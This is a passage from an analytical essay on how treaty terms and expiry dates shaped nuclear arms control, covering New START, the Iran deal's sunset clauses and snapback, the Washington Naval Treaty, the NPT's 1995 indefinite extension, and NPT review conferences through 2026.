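Others outside Trump's administration shared this concern. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended a range of options for expanding the American arsenal. Pranay Vaddi, a senior arms control official under Biden, said in June 2024 that the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. If Washington has to deter Russia and China at the same time, a limit negotiated with only Russia in mind could be too low. But Biden's 2024 nuclear strategy did not order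 an increase.

China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). This gap makes a three-way treaty hard to design. If all three countries accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its whole arsenal without reaching it. Beijing would have to accept permanent inferiority under a lower limit for China alone, and a low limit for everyone would require very deep American and Russian cuts. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage and that the two larger powers should cut first. Trump said in November that Chinese officials had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. In his statement before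 the Shenzhen summit, Xi did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts first, which may or may not signal a change.

The argument about China supports seeking a different treaty more than it supports letting New START lapse with nothing in its place. The treaty's preamble anticipated a future "multilateral approach", and the treaty did not prevent either party from talking to China. An informal one-year extension would have restricted the United States only briefly. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that if the United States began expanding its arsenal, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster. Trump himself had said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

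In Koremenos's second model, a fixed term insures states against outside changes such as China's build-up. New START's fixed term did let the United States regain its freedom to deploy more weapons without breaking a promise. But in the theory, states use the end of the term to agree on a better treaty, and in 2026 the United States and Russia had not begun to negotiate one.

### The Iran deal's staggered end dates

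On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the others lifted sanctions. Most of the limits concerned enrichment, in which centrifuges raise the share of uranium's fissile isotope. Uranium enriched to a few per cent can fuel a power station, and uranium enriched to about 90 per cent can be used in a bomb.

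The Iran nuclear deal was a set of voluntary measures rather than a treaty, but the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed it in resolution 2231. Under the deal, ministers were to meet at least every two years to review progress and make decisions by consensus. The main limits on enrichment ended on fixed dates regardless of what the ministers concluded.

Three sources give the durations of the main commitments: USIP's *The Final Deal*, which reproduces the agreement; the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015); and a summary by the Luxembourg Forum. Most of the commitments ran from Implementation Day, when the lifting of sanctions began. A report to the UN Security Council (2018) dates Implementation Day to 16 January 2016. The resolution's ten-year term began earlier, on Adoption Day in October 2015.

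| Commitment | Duration | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on research into advanced centrifuges | 8 years, then gradual loosening | From January 2024 |
| Resolution 2231, including the power to restore UN sanctions | 10 years | 18 October 2025 |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| No enrichment above 3.67 per cent, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg | 15 years | January 2031 |
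| No uranium enrichment at the underground Fordow site | 15 years | January 2031 |
| International monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Pledge never to seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons | Permanent | None |

Critics objected that the limits would lapse while the programme remained. The Bipartisan Policy Center noted that from year eight Iran could build and stockpile advanced centrifuges, giving it a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial restrictions ended. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* cited an October 2015 letter in which the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, called for a plan to reach an annual enrichment capacity of 190,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, within 15 years. If Iran used that capacity for weapons, it could make enough fuel for almost 50 weapons a year.

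Defenders replied that the most important obligations would continue. Iran would still be bound by its pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons, by the NPT and by the inspections it requires. Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate until 2041 would also make it harder to divert material to a secret enrichment plant.

Both sides had a point, because the temporary and permanent obligations gave different kinds of protection. Inspections would help other governments discover if Iran was making a bomb. The limits on centrifuges and stockpiles gave them time to react, because negotiators designed the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. After the limits expired, a bomb would still have been illegal, but other governments would have had less time to react. Whether that was acceptable depended partly on what they expected to happen during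 the 10 or 15 years the limits lasted, and on whether they could have negotiated longer ones.

The sunset clauses affected the deal's politics before any of these nuclear limits had expired. Trump cited the clauses among his reasons for withdrawing the United States on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Critics had feared that the 300-kilogram and 3.67 per cent limits would last only 15 years. Iran exceeded both in July 2019, after about three and a half years, in response to renewed American sanctions, and by 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent.

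### Snapback in 2025

Resolution 2231 contained a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the earlier UN sanctions without a new vote to impose them. A participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that another was failing to perform its commitments. If the Council did not adopt a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they returned automatically. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain or France could restore the sanctions even if every other member of the Council objected, and Russia and China could not veto their return. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most members of the Council held that it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

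The power to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The Council had decided that the resolution's provisions would end after ten years and that it would then remove the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the deadline. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, restored access for inspectors and accounted for its stock of highly enriched uranium, but the three countries and Iran reached no agreement.

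Russia and China proposed postponing the end date by six months, to 18 April 2026, to allow more time for diplomacy. Four members of the Security Council voted for their draft, nine against, and two abstained, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, which reproduces the text. Sanctions were due to return the day after the vote.

The deadline encouraged the Europeans to act because they would soon lose their strongest means of enforcing Iran's 15-year limits, which still had more than five years to run on paper. It gave them some leverage during the summer of 2025 but also made it risky to wait for a better offer. They used the threat once, and it did not produce a new agreement.

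The end date did not settle the legal position either. Iran's mission to the UN maintains that resolution 2231 and all its provisions ended on 18 October 2025, the Russian state outlet Sputnik Iran reported in June in *واکنش ایران به نشست شورای امنیت* (2026). The Security Council's permanent members were still arguing over the restored sanctions in September 2026, according to Middle East Monitor's *Permanent 5 members clash in UN Security Council over Iran sanctions snapback* (2026). A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the Council's expert panel on Iran, according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026). The dispute over Iran's programme also reached the NPT's review conference that year.

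### The Washington Naval Treaty

Unlike New START, which had an end date, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 continued unless a party gave notice. The British Empire, the United States, Japan, France and Italy used it to limit their capital ships, the largest warships apart from aircraft carriers. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each in replacement ships, Japan 315,000 (three-fifths as much), and France and Italy 175,000 each.

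Article XXI of the Washington Naval Treaty required a conference as soon as possible after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. Any party could request one earlier if a change of circumstances materially affected its naval security. Article XXII let a party at war suspend most of its obligations after giving notice, which New START's articles do not allow.

Article XXIII allowed any party to end the treaty on or after 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice. If no party had given notice, the treaty would have stayed in force after that date. Once a party gave notice, all five had to meet in conference within a year.

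Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936. The formal letter, printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), contains no reasons. In an accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the system of ratios. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and when none agreed it acted alone. Like China today, Japan was the smaller power in a negotiation over limits, and it would no longer accept a lower limit than the larger powers.

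In a State Department press release of December 29, 1934, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull answered that countries with different defensive needs could have equal security without equal armaments (Hull 1934). He also stressed that the treaty would remain in force for two more years, during which the powers could negotiate. New START's parties had no comparable period. They knew the expiry date five years ahead, but the treaty did not require them to meet before then, or require either party to announce that it wanted the limits to end.

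The naval powers did use the notice period to negotiate. They met in London in December 1935, as Article XXIII required, while the old limits still applied. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and left the conference in January 1936. In March, Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty that restricted the size and guns of individual ships but not each fleet's total tonnage. The Washington limits ended on 31 December 1936.

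## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's indefinite extension in 1995

The NPT is an unequal bargain. Five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they may not hand them over to anyone or help other states build them. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and Article VI's promise of disarmament talks. The ban on acquiring weapons applied in full as soon as a state joined, but the duty to negotiate had no deadline. Apart from the 1995 decision on the treaty's future, the other members had few ways to press the nuclear powers on disarmament.

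### Why the drafters chose 25 years

The United States and the Soviet Union, the treaty's main drafters, at first wanted it to last indefinitely. Their identical drafts of August 1967 combined an unlimited term with the usual withdrawal clause. American officials expected objections but hoped to meet them with a review conference after five years. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, they told allies that other states could use the review to ask whether the treaty was leading towards disarmament or merely preserving a nuclear monopoly.

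Several European governments wanted more than a review. West Germany feared that the treaty would stop its industry from keeping up with modern technology. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against confining future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967). He proposed that the treaty last X years and then renew automatically for every party that had not given notice at least six months before the term ended.

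Italy mainly wanted flexibility, while Switzerland also wanted leverage over the nuclear powers. The Swiss proposed a fixed term followed by a conference on renewal, which would give the nuclear powers time to limit their arsenals. Graham recounts in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) that the Swiss refused to accept "tying their hands indefinitely" if those powers made no progress.

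The Soviet Union would not let states leave easily at the end of a first term. In January 1968 the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the talks offered the compromise that became Article X(2), a majority decision on the treaty's future after 25 years. West Germany had wanted five to ten years. The Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, who wrote a history of the negotiations, suggested that 25 years reflected the age of the nuclear era at the time. Koremenos reads the period as a trial. Because Article X(2) required members to act as a majority, it also gave individual states less leverage than Italy's plan, which would have let each state leave on its own.

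By the late 1980s some governments were treating 1995 as an expiry date. India, which was not a party, called for a replacement treaty, and Nigeria warned that some states might have no incentive to endorse an extension. Thomas Graham, then general counsel of the US arms control agency, replied that if the conference deadlocked, the treaty would stay in force until a majority agreed otherwise. He also argued that the conference could not attach new conditions to an extension without amending the treaty. Graham was not neutral, as he later led the American campaign for a permanent treaty, but the drafting history supports his claim about deadlock. Egypt had accepted Article X(2) in 1968 only on the understanding that it could not end the treaty after 25 years, and no government in the negotiations had argued that it would.

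### The contest for a majority

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995 with three legal options:

- The parties could make the treaty permanent.
- They could extend it for a single fixed period, after which it would end.
- They could extend it for a series of fixed periods. Each new period could require a majority vote, or it could begin automatically unless a majority voted to stop it.

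Italy and Switzerland now supported a permanent treaty. The Cold War was over, and the United States had given its European allies security guarantees and conventional military aid. The main opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that had stayed outside the Cold War alliances. The nuclear powers' record on disarmament had disappointed many of its members. Indonesia and others proposed rolling 25-year periods, and Venezuela at one point suggested an extension of only five years.

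Article X(2) required a majority of all the parties, so an absent state in effect counted against any proposal. Only 84 of 140 parties had taken part in the 1990 review conference, and with that turnout 71 of them would have had to agree on an extension. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how the United States therefore worked to raise attendance. It proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small countries have diplomatic missions, and the US Department of Energy paid for a Palauan representative's flight. According to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995), 175 of the 178 parties came, and 90 were needed for a majority.

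The United States also put pressure on opponents of indefinite extension. US officials reminded Mexico of its recent financial rescue by the United States. The White House contacted the leaders of Mexico and Venezuela about their chief delegates, according to *Extending the NPT* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), which records a reunion of diplomats from the conference. Venezuela's ambassador resigned when his government changed its position.

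South Africa offered opponents of a permanent treaty a set of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation in return for accepting the extension. It had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal and joined the NPT in 1991, and had joined the Non-Aligned Movement only in 1994. Two weeks before the conference, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki met ministers and officials in Pretoria. Jean du Preez, who was at the meeting, recalls in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension, but Mbeki thought the treaty too important to risk. Du Preez and his colleague Peter Goosen had one night to draft the principles.

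Nzo presented the idea on 19 April. Every review conference could use the principles as a "yardstick", though they would not amend the treaty. He also opposed deciding the extension by a bare majority, which he thought would weaken the treaty. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked the South Africans for a draft, and about 25 delegations negotiated it through 11 versions. Most governments had no part in the wording. South Africa's stance also helped prevent the Non-Aligned Movement from uniting behind a 25-year rolling extension.

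By the 5 May deadline, Canada had submitted a proposal for indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states. Eight more joined later, making 111, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Indonesia's rival proposal eventually had 14 sponsors, and Mexico submitted its own.

Du Preez doubts that all of Canada's supporters would have voted for its proposal. Some delegates privately admitted that they had signed without instructions from their capitals. Two advocacy groups studied the speeches and counted only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional indefinite extension, with about 92 undecided or backing alternatives. Malaysia's delegate said indefinite extension would have lost a secret ballot. A signature on a formal proposal is probably better evidence of a government's intentions than a general speech, and Canada had 21 more signatures than it needed.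 But the signatures don't show how delegates would have voted in secret, and the parties never agreed whether a ballot should be secret or open.

### Adoption without a vote

Dhanapala avoided the dispute over voting by asking the conference to recognise that a majority for indefinite extension already existed. Opponents could accept this as a fact without supporting the extension. The wish to avoid a vote gave Egypt leverage. Egyptian diplomats knew they could not stop the extension, but they could spoil the appearance of agreement by calling for a vote. Egypt wanted action on Israel, which had never joined the NPT and had nuclear facilities that the IAEA did not inspect. Onderco and Nuti report that Egypt insisted that the conference vote on both the extension and a Middle East resolution, or on neither.

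Egypt refused to sponsor a Middle East resolution without a reference to Israel by name, which the United States would not accept. The United States, Britain and Russia, the three governments that hold the treaty's official documents, therefore sponsored the resolution instead. On 11 May Dhanapala put three decisions to the conference together, and nobody objected. The conference then waived its 24-hour rule and adopted the Middle East resolution, with a late change to its first paragraph, also without a vote.

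Egypt, Syria and Nigeria then said that they could not support an indefinite extension under the circumstances, and Malaysia denied that there had been a consensus.

### The four texts

NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* reproduces the package of three decisions and a resolution. The first decision strengthened the review process by continuing the five-yearly review conferences and adding preparatory meetings, normally of ten working days, in each of the three years before. The review conferences would assess the past and set goals for the future, though later ones often failed to agree on either. The second decision contained the principles and objectives that South Africa had proposed, including a programme of action on disarmament. The third extended the treaty indefinitely. The resolution called on every state in the Middle East to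 join the NPT and to work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Governments disagreed about whether the extension depended on the other two decisions adopted with it. Iran called it a "conditional indefinite extension", while the nuclear powers regarded each decision as separate. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes an integrated package that Indonesia, South Africa and many others had insisted on. The extension decision's preamble emphasises the other two decisions, but its operative sentence makes the treaty permanent without any condition. The nuclear powers had the three decisions listed on separate lines so that nobody could read the extension as depending on the others. The link was therefore political, and breaking a promise made in the other decisions would not reopen the question of the treaty's duration.

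The promises have fared badly, although not uniformly. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, and Craig and colleagues give most of the later record:

| Agreed in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996 | Negotiators finished in 1996, but the treaty is not in force. Nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, have still to ratify it |
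| Begin talks immediately on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and conclude them early | Negotiations have not begun |
| Make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons | The American and Russian stocks fell sharply, but no agreed limits have applied since February 2026 and no talks are under way |
| Work towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | The zone does not exist, and Israel remains outside the NPT |

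The parties kept the first promise as written, since it required them only to negotiate a test ban, not to bring it into force. Their record on reductions is also better than critics sometimes allow. Malaysia's delegate put the American and Russian stocks at 40,000 warheads in 1995, and each country now has somewhat more than 5,000. The 1995 decision probably accounts for little of that fall, because the two governments were already cutting their arsenals under bilateral agreements. The promise on fissile material is the clearest failure. The Middle East resolution was bound to be difficult to carry out because it depended on Israel, which had no part in the bargain.

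Switzerland told the conference it expected that, by 2000, the bans on testing and on fissile material production would be in force and the five nuclear powers would have agreed a timetable for large reductions, but none of this happened.

### Did the non-nuclear states give up their leverage?

Craig and colleagues argue that by making the treaty permanent, states without nuclear weapons gave up their only means of extracting concessions from the nuclear powers. They received nothing legally binding or enforceable in return. Nigeria similarly warned at the time that a permanent treaty with no timetable would remove the urgency from disarmament talks. Malaysia argued that rolling 25-year periods would in practice have kept the treaty going indefinitely while preserving a legal occasion to judge the nuclear powers.

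The approaching decision seems to have given other states some influence. The Acronym Institute lists a series of concessions made in the weeks before the conference. On 4 April, Britain announced that it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Two days later, Britain and France dropped their proposal to exempt safety tests from the test ban. On 11 April, the Security Council updated its security assurances, which concern protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack or threats.

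The nuclear powers may have been willing to concede more in return for the indefinite extension. Onderco and Nuti report that the United States was ready to consider a binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that lacked them, but never had to offer it. The other members might have won that promise by holding out longer, but China had resisted changes on the issue, so American willingness alone might not have been enough.

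However, the threat to withhold an extension was weaker than it looked. If Graham was right about the default, a deadlock would have left the treaty in force, so opponents would have angered the United States for little gain. Many of them also depended on the treaty to keep their neighbours from building nuclear weapons, so they could not easily bargain by threatening to end it. South Africa told the conference that weakening the NPT would severely endanger countries like itself.

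Supporters of a permanent treaty also argued that a fixed term could encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. Graham reasoned that if the treaty might end on a known date, its members would feel pressure to be ready to obtain nuclear weapons immediately afterwards. A renewal could also fall in the middle of a crisis. According to a United Nations (1995) summary record, Belarus, which had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, asked delegates to imagine the Soviet collapse without the NPT and warned that similar situations could arise again.

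Du Preez notes that under a 25-year rolling extension, the parties would have faced their next decision at the review conference held in 2022, which ended without agreement. He thinks the hostility between governments that year might have made renewing the treaty impossible.

The failure of the 2022 conference is weaker evidence against rolling terms than it first appears, because that conference needed consensus, whereas Article X(2) required only a majority for the 1995 decision. If the parties had kept the majority rule for later renewals, a few objectors could not have blocked one. If the periods had renewed automatically unless a majority voted to stop them, the treaty would have continued despite a deadlock in 2022. Requiring a positive vote for each new period would have created the greatest risk of the treaty lapsing, but it would also have given the non-nuclear states the most leverage,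 because the nuclear powers would have needed their votes every time.

There is also little sign that the approaching 1995 decision on extension destroyed confidence in the treaty. Membership rose from 140 in 1989 to 178 by the time of the conference. France and China joined in 1992, and Algeria joined only months before the decision. The rise is imperfect evidence for fixed terms, since the end of the Cold War, the creation of new states and American lobbying all raised membership in those years.

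Government archives could help decide between the two positions. If British and French files show that officials made the April concessions to win votes, and would otherwise have refused them, then non-nuclear states gave up real leverage by extending the treaty indefinitely. The same files could show how much further each government was prepared to go. Researchers could also compare the concessions made before 1995 with those made before ordinary review conferences, when the treaty's survival was not at stake. If the concessions were similar, the extension vote added little to the leverage non-nuclear states already had.

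Useful evidence for the claim about confidence would come from countries that were technically able to build a bomb. Records from the early 1990s might show whether their officials kept weapons options open because the treaty could end. If they did, and closed those options after May 1995, permanence had a security benefit that does not appear in the disarmament record. Even good archives could not show what the parties would have done at a second renewal. Craig and colleagues accept that nobody can say whether a harder line in 1995 would have produced more disarmament.

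## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences, 1975 to 2026

After 1995, states without nuclear weapons had to rely mainly on the review conferences to press the nuclear powers on disarmament. Eleven conferences have met since 1975. Four agreed on a final document, and the 1995 conference adopted decisions on extending the treaty but no final document. The other six ended without agreement on substance.

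The table draws mainly on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) for the conferences up to 2015. The last two rows follow *10th NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova, 2022) and *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

| Year | Final document? | Main cause of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | The Swedish president led strongly, and delegations put their reservations on record |
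| 1980 | No | Disputes over disarmament and nuclear exports |
| 1985 | Yes | The text openly recorded a disagreement over a nuclear test ban |
| 1990 | No | Deadlock over a test ban |
| 1995 | No, but three decisions and a resolution | The nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty and gave promises in return |
| 2000 | Yes | The nuclear powers and seven other states settled the disarmament text in private |
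| 2005 | No | Procedural disputes, partly about the promises of 2000, used up most of the time |
| 2010 | Yes, with consensus only on the action plan | Arab states accepted the Middle East text, and Iran chose not to block it |
| 2015 | No | The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No | Russia rejected text on Ukraine's nuclear plants |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over a paragraph on Iran |

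### The promises of 2000 and 2010

Only the 2000 conference agreed in full on both a review of the previous five years and a plan for the next five, according to *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). The conference president largely wrote the 1975 document, which ran to under 5,000 words, and governments attached their own interpretations to it. In 1985 the parties stated their disagreement over a test ban so plainly that one scholar called the result a "bogus consensus".

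At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, which went further than Article VI's duty to negotiate. It was the sixth of 13 practical steps on disarmament. The others included bringing the test ban treaty into force and making arms reductions irreversible. The nuclear powers negotiated the text with the New Agenda Coalition, a group of seven states pressing for disarmament.

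The parties soon disagreed about what they had accepted. The eleventh step reaffirmed the goal of general and complete disarmament, which covers conventional weapons too. Some governments argued that the nuclear powers had to eliminate their arsenals only as part of that wider process. Others pointed out that the undertaking to eliminate those arsenals was a separate step with no condition attached.

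At a preparatory meeting in 2004, the United States and France resisted any wording that would treat the 13 steps as lasting commitments. The 2005 conference then spent more than two weeks on its agenda and the division of work, because the two governments wanted no reference to earlier outcomes and Egypt insisted on one. That left the main committees time for six sessions each instead of the 17 originally possible. Several nuclear powers disavowed the steps, so the outcome of the most successful review became a new source of dispute at the next one.

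The 2010 conference divided its final document in two. The conference president took responsibility for the review of past performance, which the conference merely noted, and the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions by consensus. The plan had 22 actions on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The parties also endorsed a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Iran had opposed the committees' drafts for weeks, but the Arab states were satisfied with the Middle East text and would not support an attempt to block the final document.

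An exact count of promises kept would mean little, since many of the actions ask states only to "consider" or "address" something. Mukhatzhanova judges that the nuclear powers failed to carry out most of the agreed disarmament steps. Some promises were specific enough to check:

| Promise | Agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the START II arms treaty into force and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2000 | START II never took effect, and the United States left the other treaty in 2002 |
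| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, aiming to finish in five years | 2000 | Not kept, like the similar promise of 1995 |
| Refrain from nuclear test explosions | 2000 | Largely kept, although the United States has accused Russia and China of testing |
| Bring New START into force | 2010 | Kept in 2011 |
| Hold the Middle East conference in 2012 | 2010 | The conference did not take place |
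| Report to the other parties on disarmament in 2014 | 2010 | Kept, but updated reports in 2015 varied greatly in detail |

These commitments are only a selection, so the even split between kept and broken does not measure the overall record. The reviews also contributed little to the successes. The United States and Russia had already signed New START when the 2010 conference opened, and the nuclear powers had stopped announced explosive testing before 2000. The duty to report is the clearest case of a review leading governments to do something they might not have done otherwise, and it required them to provide information rather than disarm.

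### Why the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed

The 2015 dispute began when the promised 2012 Middle East conference did not take place. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in protest, and in 2015 Arab states proposed that the UN Secretary-General convene the conference within 180 days. The United States and Britain considered the plan too prescriptive, and together with Canada they rejected the review conference president's draft on the final evening. Britain said that the Middle East was its only objection. Governments also disagreed sharply on disarmament, so the draft might have met other opposition even if those three had accepted it.

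Egypt and the United States settled their differences over the Middle East early in the 2022 conference, which the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed by two years. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Russia wanted every paragraph on Ukraine's nuclear facilities deleted, however neutral, and brought its amendments to the conference president only on the last afternoon. Every other party was prepared to accept the draft.

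A different timetable for the Middle East conference might have satisfied the three objectors in 2015. In 2022, Ukraine's supporters and Russia probably could not have agreed on any wording about the occupied plant. Mukhatzhanova suggests that Russia came to this conclusion early, made little effort to negotiate and hoped another government would reject the document first.

### The 2026 conference

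The eleventh conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, during a conflict over the nuclear facilities of Iran, a party to the treaty. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking Iran again in February 2026. Iran's facilities were under IAEA safeguards, but the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. On the first day of the conference, the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of more than 30 largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

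President Do Hung Viet tried to leave more time for bargaining by publishing a first draft in the second week. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that his predecessor produced a comparable draft only in the last week of the 2022 conference. The 2026 draft was also much shorter than the unadopted 2022 text, which had 187 paragraphs reviewing the past and 102 on future action.

| Draft | Date | Length |
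|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 May | 13 pages, with 16 introductory and 91 main paragraphs |
| First revision | 13 May | 14 pages |
| Second revision | 17 May | 19 introductory and 93 main paragraphs |
| Third revision | 21 May | 7 introductory and 45 main paragraphs |
| Final draft | 22 May | 8 pages |

The first revision was longer because Viet tried to include governments' suggestions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. In the last week he asked delegations to comment paragraph by paragraph, and after two full sessions they had not finished the introduction. Elbahtimy explains that this method kept governments from trading a concession on one subject for a gain on another. Viet moved the talks behind closed doors and then cut the text by about half.

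#### The paragraph on Iran

Early drafts contained long passages on Iran's breaches of its safeguards agreement and on the attacks on its facilities. The final draft replaced them with paragraph 15, which called in general terms for compliance with safeguards and added that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Viet left the paragraph in brackets to mark it as unsettled.

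The United States insisted that the text name Iran. Iran rejected the sentence naming it and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, adds that Iran opposed being singled out in a document that otherwise treated the parties equally. Rauf faults both sides for holding the conference to their own demands.

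The sentence would have added almost nothing to Iran's obligations. The NPT already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran had made nearly the same pledge in the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran and the United States disagreed about whose conduct the conference would criticise. Under the consensus rule, a party can veto criticism of itself. Iraq used this power in 2000, when delegates settled for a sentence noting a recent inspection and the importance of Iraq's cooperation. Neither Iran nor the United States accepted such a compromise in 2026.

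#### What the other governments removed

The last round removed a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons programme and another recalling the IAEA's five principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected. Elbahtimy (2026) records in *One Day To Go* that an earlier revision had already removed a broader passage on Ukraine's nuclear facilities. Japan, South Korea and several European governments were unhappy with the deletions, so each concession to Russia made the document less attractive to other governments.

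The five nuclear powers disagreed publicly about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Kimball reports that they forced the removal of a call to begin "negotiations on disarmament" and even one to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft asked them only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks. The nuclear powers thus declined to restate a duty they had already accepted under Article VI of the NPT, which requires negotiations in good faith.

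Other deletions reflected narrower interests. The second revision had included a call for the United States and Russia to keep observing New START's limits. Removing it suited the United States, while Russia and China wanted the United States to consider a further year of restraint. The text also lost an appeal for the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, although China says it already follows this policy, and a statement that the NPT's indefinite extension does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely.

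Non-nuclear states prevailed on one issue, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States tried to remove support for the treaty from the draft, but most delegations insisted on keeping it. The final draft still called on the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty and refrain from testing.

#### Viet's decision not to present the text

On the last evening, Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made any opponent object in public. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes this as one of a president's strongest powers. Viet instead announced that the parties were not in a position to agree and that he would not present the draft. He told reporters that he had seen there was no consensus, so no state had blocked it, and that he wanted to remain neutral.

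His choice spared the United States or Iran, depending on the wording, from formally rejecting the text, and it left no official record of who would have accepted it. At the closing session, the American delegate blamed Iran and said his own government had been ready to join a consensus. Elbahtimy thinks other disputes could also have blocked the draft, and that by the end many of the treaty's usual supporters were indifferent to it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise contrasts Russia's lone objection in 2022 with the 2026 conference, which several governments were prepared to obstruct.

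### Whether the reviews updated the treaty

No review conference has amended the NPT. The largest practical change to its operation, the Additional Protocol, came through the IAEA. Under the safeguards system of 1971, inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material and facilities that a state declared. They concentrated on countries with large civilian industries, such as Canada, West Germany and Japan. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspections ordered by the UN Security Council revealed that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme that the other parties did not know about when they reviewed the treaty in 1990.

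The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing authority, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites, but others needed a new legal basis. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each state may conclude with the agency. A state that does so reports on a wider range of activities, including uranium mining, and gives inspectors access to more places. The agency can then look for a secret programme, as well as check known material, by comparing the state's declarations with satellite images and collecting samples across the state's territory.

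The Additional Protocol changed what participating states had to do without amending the NPT or waiting for all its members to agree, but it binds only the states that accept it. Review conferences have repeatedly failed to settle whether it should be a standard requirement. In 2000 some governments wanted to make it an integral part of safeguards, and others resisted. Many non-aligned states objected to accepting more inspections while Israel remained outside the treaty and the nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

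Export rules developed in a similar way. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to require safeguards on all of a non-nuclear buyer's nuclear material before selling to it. States had argued over this condition at review conferences for years. States frustrated with the pace of disarmament also went outside the review process and negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, which now has 99 parties but none of the nuclear powers.

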